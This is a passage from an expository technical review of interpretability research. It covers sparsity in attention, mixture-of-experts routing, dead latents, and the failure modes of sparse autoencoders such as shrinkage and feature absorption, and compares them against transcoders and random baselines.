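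Counting heads is fairer than counting links, for the same reason that counting nodes was fairer in pruned networks. Training had already removed over 99.5% of all links, so any circuit would contain far fewer of them. The sparse circuits used a larger share of the links available to them than the dense circuits did. The comparison also lacks a dense model with the same amount of extra training, a control that Zhang's pruning study showed to be important.

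Having fewer links still makes a prediction easier to trace. When the sparse GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Calculating how attention connects the features in a graph of such a prediction took minutes instead of hours.

The sparse model is a poor guide to the original, however. Only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both, and the overlap between individual links was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for mismatched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganize. Someone who needs to explain a model already in use would therefore have to switch to the sparse version and study that instead. This is feasible, since the training took one GPU 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

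### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models already leave most of their neurons idle, because it saves compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks called *experts*. A *router* scores the experts for each token, and only the top few run:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Unlike TopK, the router selects experts before any of them run, so the neurons in unselected experts use no compute.

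Yang and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP whose neurons switch on and off in blocks. Width and sparsity both seemed to help in the smaller models, so mixture-of-experts models might be easier to interpret without any extra work. But they are much less sparse than the story model. In gpt-oss-20b, 4 of 32 experts run per token and every neuron in those experts can be active, so up to one neuron in eight is active, compared with one in a thousand in the story model.

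Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) provide the most favorable evidence in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They compared 12 language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of $k$ neurons. If the classifier works well with one neuron, the model probably has a neuron for that concept. Single-neuron classifiers did much better in experts than in dense layers, and better still in models that run a smaller share of their experts. The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE also beat a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of weights.

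The test somewhat favors experts, though. Herbst and colleagues scored each expert only on the tokens the router sent it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They describe balancing the examples before this step, not after it. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95. They also kept the best expert for each concept, and the best of hundreds of scores on small samples will be high partly by luck. Both effects would raise scores more as routing becomes sparser, which matches the trend they found.

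They then treated whole experts as the units to explain. A language model read the passages where an expert had its largest effect and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to recognize new passages. Most labels reached an F1 above 0.8. The labels described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language) or completing chemical names that end in "-amine".

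In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that an expert typically handles many subjects. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They also sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features of an expert with one subject should fall into one group, while random features would fall into 16.6 groups on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, about a third of the way from random to a single subject. The router chose one expert for both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

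Requiring a single group is a strict standard, since a broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50. Still, herbs and programming are hard to fit into one subject.

The two groups tested the same kind of label and got very different scores:

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages where the expert was active | Those with its largest effects | Any in which the router chose it |
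| Share of passages with the expert active | 50% | 15% |
| F1 of always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 of the labels | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.38 (gpt-oss-20b) and 0.31 (OLMoE) |

When Lasy and colleagues wrote longer descriptions that listed an expert's different features, the scores rose to 0.49 and 0.60. This suggests that the short labels had failed because they covered only part of what the experts did. Both results can be right, because an expert may have one clear function where its effect is largest and many others the rest of the time. Similarly, descriptions of a neuron's strongest activations often miss its weaker ones.

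Herbst and colleagues also tested their labels on new sentences. The labeled expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word, and in 80% of cases the router didn't select it for sentences written for other experts. But OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so being in the top eight means little more than being selected, and an expert picked at random would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway.

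### Why experts collect unrelated subjects

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. The first is that two subjects that seldom occur together interfere little with each other, so one expert can store both, much as rare features can share a neuron. The second is *load balancing*, a training penalty that makes the router use all experts about equally. If a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router still has to spread it over every expert, which prevents any one of them from becoming the medical expert.

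Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace the router's choices to simple geometry. A router multiplies a token's activations $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get its scores. For two tokens, the scores can therefore differ only by a limited amount:

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert\le\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert$$

Tokens with similar activations must get similar scores, and they usually go to the same experts. Tokens with different activations can also get similar scores, because $P$ may ignore the direction in which they differ. An expert's specialty therefore depends on how the model arranges its activations, which nobody fully understands in dense models either.

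They also found evidence against the idea that experts specialize by subject. When different models answered the same math question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deep layers, prompts on unrelated subjects could activate almost the same experts, and the experts used for a prompt didn't predict which ones the model would use while writing its answer.

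A mixed expert could still contain clean neurons. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), some experts in toy models gave certain features their own directions, and the router used those experts more when those features were present. Lasy and colleagues accept this kind of result and argue that it concerns the experts' weights, while their own result concerns the router's choices.

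Much smaller experts might also help. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses experts that each write in a single direction, which makes them similar to single neurons. The paper describes them as monosemantic by construction, but only 15% specialized in a recognizable category, such as time or finance. Yang and colleagues instead made ordinary experts sparser inside, using ReLU neurons and a router that tends to select the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. They report that the resulting language model predicted text better than GPT-2 and was easier to interpret than features from sparse autoencoders. If so, the benefit came from sparsity added for interpretability, beyond what efficient routing already provides.

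### Dead neurons

Strong limits on activity can cause many neurons to almost never fire. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, call this a collapse of interpretability. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents to a network that compresses and rebuilds simple artificial images. Over 50 passes through the data, they lowered the number of active latents per image from 500 to 50. In a second version, they used an increasing L1 penalty instead.

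| Images | Dead with 500 active | Dead with 50 active | Dead with L1 | Dead after 100 more passes with 50 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (black and white, five properties) | 1.2% | 34.4% | 41.7% | 34.7% |
| Shapes3D (color, six properties) | 4.8% | 62.7% | 90.6% | 59.8% |

Most of the dead latents never became active again, even though training included repeated attempts to revive them. Yet the network reconstructed the images as accurately as before. A standard score for how well it separated the images' properties also stayed stable, which Roy and colleagues call a paradox. But the score measures the ten numbers into which the network compresses each image, and the dead latents are in a dictionary attached to another layer, so one can easily change without the other.

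A dead latent is also no harder to understand than a weight of zero. It adds nothing to the output, so a person can skip it. What matters is whether the remaining latents have clear meanings, and the number of dead ones was a poor guide to that. During the extra training on Shapes3D, the number of latents that carried a lot of information about one property rose by 82%, while the share of dead ones barely moved. On dSprites, the number of specialized latents fell by 54%, again with almost no change in the dead. (It is unclear whether specialization on dSprites had fallen in the first place, because the paper gives 1,188 specialized latents as the count for 50 active latents in one place and for 500 in another.)

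The definition of "dead" also varies. Roy and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 images. Korznikov and colleagues used a limit of one token in a million. With 8 of 8,192 neurons active, the average neuron in their story model fires on slightly fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens, so it would count as dead under the 1-in-1,000 limit. So would the neuron for lessons at the end of a story, which fires on 0.03% of tokens and has one of the clearest meanings in the model.

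Halving the limit changed Roy and colleagues' figures only slightly, so most of their dead latents were probably nearly silent. Such latents waste capacity, and in a harder task they could mean that the network has lost rare features. A rise in reconstruction error would be more direct evidence of this, but Roy and colleagues didn't find one.

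## Sparse autoencoders and the effects of their sparsity penalty

Roy and colleagues counted dead latents in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers can attach to almost any trained model to describe its activations. The other methods put pressure on the model itself, through its activity, size or connections. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't make the model any simpler. It only influences how the autoencoder describes the activations, and that description may or may not match what the model computes.

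### A second network with its own penalty

Let $x$ be the list of activations at one point in the model, such as the residual stream at one token. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are the latents, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the columns together form the dictionary. In the original version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latents:

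$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

A sparse autoencoder's training objective is close to the one Olshausen and Field used for image patches, but it is applied to a model's activations instead of pixels. Zhao explains that too little sparsity leaves features mixed together and too much discards information.

The columns also need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could halve every latent's activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

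### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty distorts even the simplest case. Suppose that a feature has strength $a$, that its direction is perpendicular to all others, and that one latent represents it with activation $f$. The loss is then

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f=a-\lambda/2$, or $f=0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 gets none. This effect, called *shrinkage*, makes every active latent's activation too low by the same amount, however strong the feature is.

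Newer versions avoid it by controlling which latents are active without penalizing the size of their activations. Barez and colleagues describe four:

- *Gated* autoencoders use one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent and leaves activations above it unchanged.
- *TopK* keeps the K largest latents for each token.
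- *BatchTopK* keeps an average of K latents per token over a batch of text, so complicated tokens can have more than simple ones.

Researchers now use the original L1 version mainly as a baseline. A new method can therefore look better than this baseline partly because it avoids shrinkage, even if its dictionary is no better.

### From early successes to doubts

The first studies used small transformers and found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The latents generally had clearer meanings than the models' neurons. Researchers then trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Autoencoders were a big advance over reading neurons because they gave researchers latents to label in models that nobody had trained to be interpretable.

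Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool, but the survey by Barez and colleagues describes systematic faults. Several of these come directly from the sparsity penalty. The survey advises researchers to treat a dictionary as one possible approximate description of the activations, since other dictionaries may reconstruct them equally well.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature represented by one latent in a small dictionary can *split* into several latents in a larger one. "Math", for example, may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for words starting with L in one dictionary, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Splitting does little harm if a researcher finds all the latents.

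A related fault, *absorption*, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. An autoencoder could give each feature its own latent. It could also build the general feature into the latent for "short", so that this latent's column points halfway between the two directions. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly, but their L1 penalties differ:

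| Word | Separate latents | L1 penalty | Merged latent for "short" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | General latent at 1 | 1 | General latent at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | Both latents at 1 | 2 | Merged latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged latent needs an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ because the sum of the two features has that length and the latent's column has length 1. The penalty therefore favors merging the features. The general latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short".

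The saving depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". If "short" could occur alone, the merged latent would add "starts with S" when that feature was absent, and cancelling the addition would require a dictionary column for that purpose.

TopK removes the L1 penalty but not the incentive to merge latents. Two separate latents use two of the K active slots, while a merged latent uses one and leaves the other free to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere. The newer methods therefore fix shrinkage but not absorption. Splitting can arise in the same way. If "math" always appears with a subfield that has its own latent, latents that merge "math" with each subfield can cover every case, making a separate "math" latent unnecessary.

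Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned a merged latent for the two. The merger was less complete when the strength of the general feature varied, because a merged latent can't adjust the two features separately. With both features at strength 1, the merged latent had an activation of 1.27 and the general latent 0.22, for a total of 1.49, still well below the total of 2 for separate latents.

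### The missing word "short"

The example of "short" comes from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Google DeepMind has published many autoencoders for it in a collection called Gemma Scope. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letters of words and trained linear classifiers, or *probes*, to identify each letter from its activations. They then looked for latents that matched the probes.

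One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

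Ablating the latent for "short" damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect when the probe's direction was first removed from the latent's column. This is good evidence that the latent carried the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, even though adding latents and tightening the sparsity limit are the two usual ways to get cleaner features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the expected latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. It also excludes layers after 17, where attention has already copied the letter to another token.

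Automatic scoring can easily miss these gaps. A typical test picks its inactive passages at random, so they are unlikely to contain one of the few words that should have activated the latent but didn't. A label like "words starting with S" can therefore score well despite its exceptions.

### The part that the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Researchers usually report the *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average:

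$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU autoencoder with 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of residual channels. With an average of 160 latents active per token, it explained 85% of the variance. Later layers can use the remaining 15%, which is not necessarily noise. In their spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues therefore added the error $x-\hat x$ back to the reconstruction to keep the model's behavior unchanged. This makes the ablations cleaner, but the latents then don't account for everything that contributes to the model's answer.

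A larger dictionary may never remove the error completely. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that part of this error doesn't break down into further linear features.

Small errors also add up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe a test with *cross-layer transcoders*, which use sparse latents to predict the outputs of MLP layers from the residual stream at earlier points. When these reconstructions replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer transformer, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make such a replacement exact for one prompt by adding a correction at each layer and freezing the attention patterns and normalization, but the resulting circuit doesn't explain the attention patterns.

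### Good reconstructions from the wrong dictionary

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that many different dictionaries can usually achieve perfect reconstruction, and that some of them contain none of the true features.

Training can also settle on an imperfect solution. In one of their examples, two perpendicular features never occur together, and only one of two latents can be active at a time. The first latent responds to both features with an activation of 1, and its column is (1/2, 1/2). The second latent is dead, so the reconstruction is (1/2, 1/2) whichever feature occurs, with a squared error of 1/2.

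Small changes to the first latent don't help, because any change that makes it represent one feature better makes it represent the other worse. The second latent is never active, so it gets no training signal. The dictionary has room for both features, yet it ends up with one polysemantic latent and one dead one. This helps explain why researchers reset dead latents to new random values during training.

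Mathematics gives few guarantees here, even for a dictionary that is already known. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two columns. A classical result guarantees that a code with $k$ active entries is the only one that sparse if

$$k<\frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big)$$

With 73,728 columns in a space of 2,304 dimensions, $\mu$ must be at least about 0.02. The guarantee therefore covers at most 24 active latents, far fewer than the 160 in the example above. It is a worst-case rule, so a code with more active latents could still be unique, but this isn't guaranteed.

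Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data. They created 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active per example. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a limit of 20 active ones, the ideal settings for this data. The researchers counted a feature as found if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

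| Method | Features found when all were equally common | Features found when most were rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Nested (Matryoshka) | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three methods that found almost nothing in the first test still explained about 67% of the variance. In the second test, all four methods explained 71% and found mainly the most common features. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether a dictionary is correct. TopK succeeded in the first test, which shows that recovering the features was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features in each example leaves less room for alternative solutions. The second test is closer to practice because features in a real model differ in frequency and often occur together, but it is still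 simpler than a real model.

According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders trained on the same real activations with only the random seed changed often share fewer than half of their latents, although common and clear latents tend to reappear. A circuit built from the other latents might look quite different after another training run.

### Autoencoders for models that have learned nothing

If clear latents come from what a model has learned, an autoencoder trained on an untrained model should have fewer of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on five versions of each model:

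- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random ones of the same average and spread
- the same, but with the trained weights kept for converting tokens to activations and back
- a control in which every token entered the trained model as fresh random noise

A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged whether marked tokens fit each description (the fuzzing test). In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier study of a one-layer transformer.

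A random transformer can score well because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. The same word still enters as the same list of numbers, and many words are rare, so an autoencoder can assign latents to particular words. A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about the word.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if these layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

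So the autoencoders found something different in trained models, but the usual score didn't measure it. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction either, since a latent that activates on many unrelated words would also have high entropy. The result undermines the use of a high score as evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless.

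### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. For each of several methods, they trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B. In the first version, they froze the decoder's columns in their random starting directions. In the second, they froze the encoder's random starting directions instead. In the third, the decoder's columns could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

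They compared the versions on reconstruction, automatic descriptions and two other tests. *Sparse probing* measures how well the best single latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. *Causal editing* changes one fact in the model, such as the country that Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

| Test | Ordinary | Nearly random decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
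|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, 160 active) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions: share of passages sorted correctly (BatchTopK, 160 active) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Sparse probing accuracy (BatchTopK, 225 active) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing score (BatchTopK, 160 or more active) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (at 160) |

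The nearly random decoder did about as well as the ordinary one on descriptions and editing, but it was still partly shaped by training. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is enough to point a column toward a real feature. The encoder was also trained without this restriction. The result therefore shows that a modest amount of learning can be enough, which is close to Korznikov and colleagues' explanation.

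The versions with completely random directions are a fairer test of whether learning matters. They left nearly three times as much variance unexplained and were clearly worse at editing. A random decoder matched the ordinary one only in sparse probing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by luck, so a good probing score is weak evidence for any dictionary.

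Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment against sparse autoencoders. They propose requiring new methods to beat these restricted versions by a wide margin.

### Practical tasks

A dictionary could still be useful even if it is wrong, provided it helped people detect or change a model's behavior. But Google DeepMind and others reported negative results on such tasks in 2025, which Korznikov and colleagues cite as a reason for their own tests.

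In their spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues matched one latent to each letter and found that no autoencoder in Gemma Scope did as well as ordinary linear probes. In autoencoders with few active latents, the matching latents were usually right when they were active but missed many words. With many active latents, they caught more words but gave more false alarms. The best compromise was about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but it varied from letter to letter, so no single strength of the sparsity penalty was right for every feature.

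The comparison favors probes in one respect, because they learn from labeled examples, while an autoencoder has to find the feature without labels. Barez and colleagues recommend considering supervised methods such as probes when researchers already know which concept they want, and see open-ended discovery as the better use for autoencoders. They also report that better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity doesn't reliably improve results on downstream tasks.

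### Recovering neurons that are already known

The story model with eight active neurons per layer allowed a more realistic recovery test. Each MLP layer's output is a sum of eight known directions, one for each active neuron, so an ideal autoencoder trained on the outputs would find exactly these directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the middle layer with 8,192 latents, eight active at a time, to match the layer's total and active neuron counts.

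They compared it with a *transcoder*, which has the same structure but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. For each of the 8,192 neurons, the researchers took the cosine similarity between its output direction and the closest column of the dictionary, then averaged the results:

| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the true directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |
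| Same, with four active latents | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| Same, with BatchTopK | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Reconstruction error (share of total variation) | 0.038 | 0.010 |

For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24. So although the autoencoder's error was under 4%, it learned something about the neurons but was far from recovering them. The transcoder did better, even though its task seems harder because it isn't given the output it has to produce.

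Korznikov and colleagues think the autoencoder can find directions that help with reconstruction but play no part in the layer's computation. A transcoder has fewer ways to do this because its latents must also respond to the right inputs.

The test suits transcoders well because the layer works like one. It uses its input to select a few neurons, then adds up their directions. Changing the number of active latents or the selection rule made the match less exact. The transcoder kept its lead every time, but all these versions still resemble the layer. In a dense model, where many neurons are active at once, nobody knows the correct directions, so we can't tell whether the advantage would be as large.

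### Changing what the penalty rewards

Since absorption comes from the objective, one response is to change the objective. *Nested* dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls, have to reconstruct the activations several times, with few latents at first and then with more. Training minimizes a weighted sum of all the errors, which Tang and colleagues write in the form

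$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x^{(i)}\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat x^{(i)}$ is the reconstruction at level $i$. Suppose the smallest level can use the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent is active on the word "short", this level reconstructs one of the two features and has a squared error of 1. If the other latent has absorbed the general feature, this level reconstructs neither and has an error of 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so the sum now favors separate latents.

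Nesting didn't solve the recovery problem, however. In the artificial data with rare features, the nested version found as few features as BatchTopK and JumpReLU, though it found slightly more features of medium frequency. In the story model, nested autoencoders also recovered the neurons much less well than nested transcoders did. Neither test measured absorption, and the artificial features occurred independently, so there were no pairs of general and specific features for nesting to separate.

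Another response is to make the computation sparse as well as the activations. Even if only a few latents are active before and after an MLP layer, every active input latent may affect every active output latent. With 32 active on each side, a single token can have up to 1,024 links. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of these links.

The method trains two TopK autoencoders together, one on the layer's input and one on its output. It then looks at the function $f$ that turns the input latents into the output latents, and calculates its *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives

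$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}$$

Each entry measures how much a small change in input latent $j$ changes output latent $i$. In addition to the two reconstruction errors, training penalizes these entries, which favors pairs of dictionaries with few links between them.

This addresses a gap, since an ordinary autoencoder's training objective doesn't reward making the next step easy to follow. But the layer's weights stay the same, so the sparse links are again a property of the description rather than of the layer itself. The links can also differ from one token to the next, whereas a weight-sparse model is missing the same connections for every token. Because a derivative measures only the effect of small changes, a link that looks absent could still matter if a researcher switched a latent off completely.

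Barez and colleagues describe training a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the dictionary's columns nearly perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description in the dictionary, which makes the sparse code easier to recover. The explanations apply to the modified model and not to the original, as with the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues.

### The price of a wider dictionary

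The L1 penalty and the limit K cover only the active latents, so a wider dictionary looks free. One way to include its cost is to measure *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. To name $k$ active latents out of $N$, we need

$$\log_2\binom{N}{k}$$

bits. For 32 latents, this comes to about 330 bits with a dictionary of 16,384 and 426 bits with one of 131,072. Both descriptions have the same L0, but the wider dictionary needs 96 more bits for every token. To break even, it would have to reconstruct the activations equally well with only about 24 active latents.

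A full comparison would also include the bits for each latent's strength, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. The dictionary's bits matter most to a person, who has to understand eight times as many entries before the names mean anything. A researcher could choose the dictionary with the shortest total description instead of the one with the fewest active latents.

Whether this prevents absorption depends on the code used to write the latents down. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present in 25% of examples and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If we encode each latent separately, the separate latents need an average of 1.10 bits per example and the merged version needs 1.01, so the misleading version still has the shorter description. A better code, which uses the fact that the specific feature always implies the general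 one, needs 0.99 bits for either version because both distinguish the same three situations. Even the best code therefore gives no reason to prefer the separate latents, although a person would find them much easier to understand.
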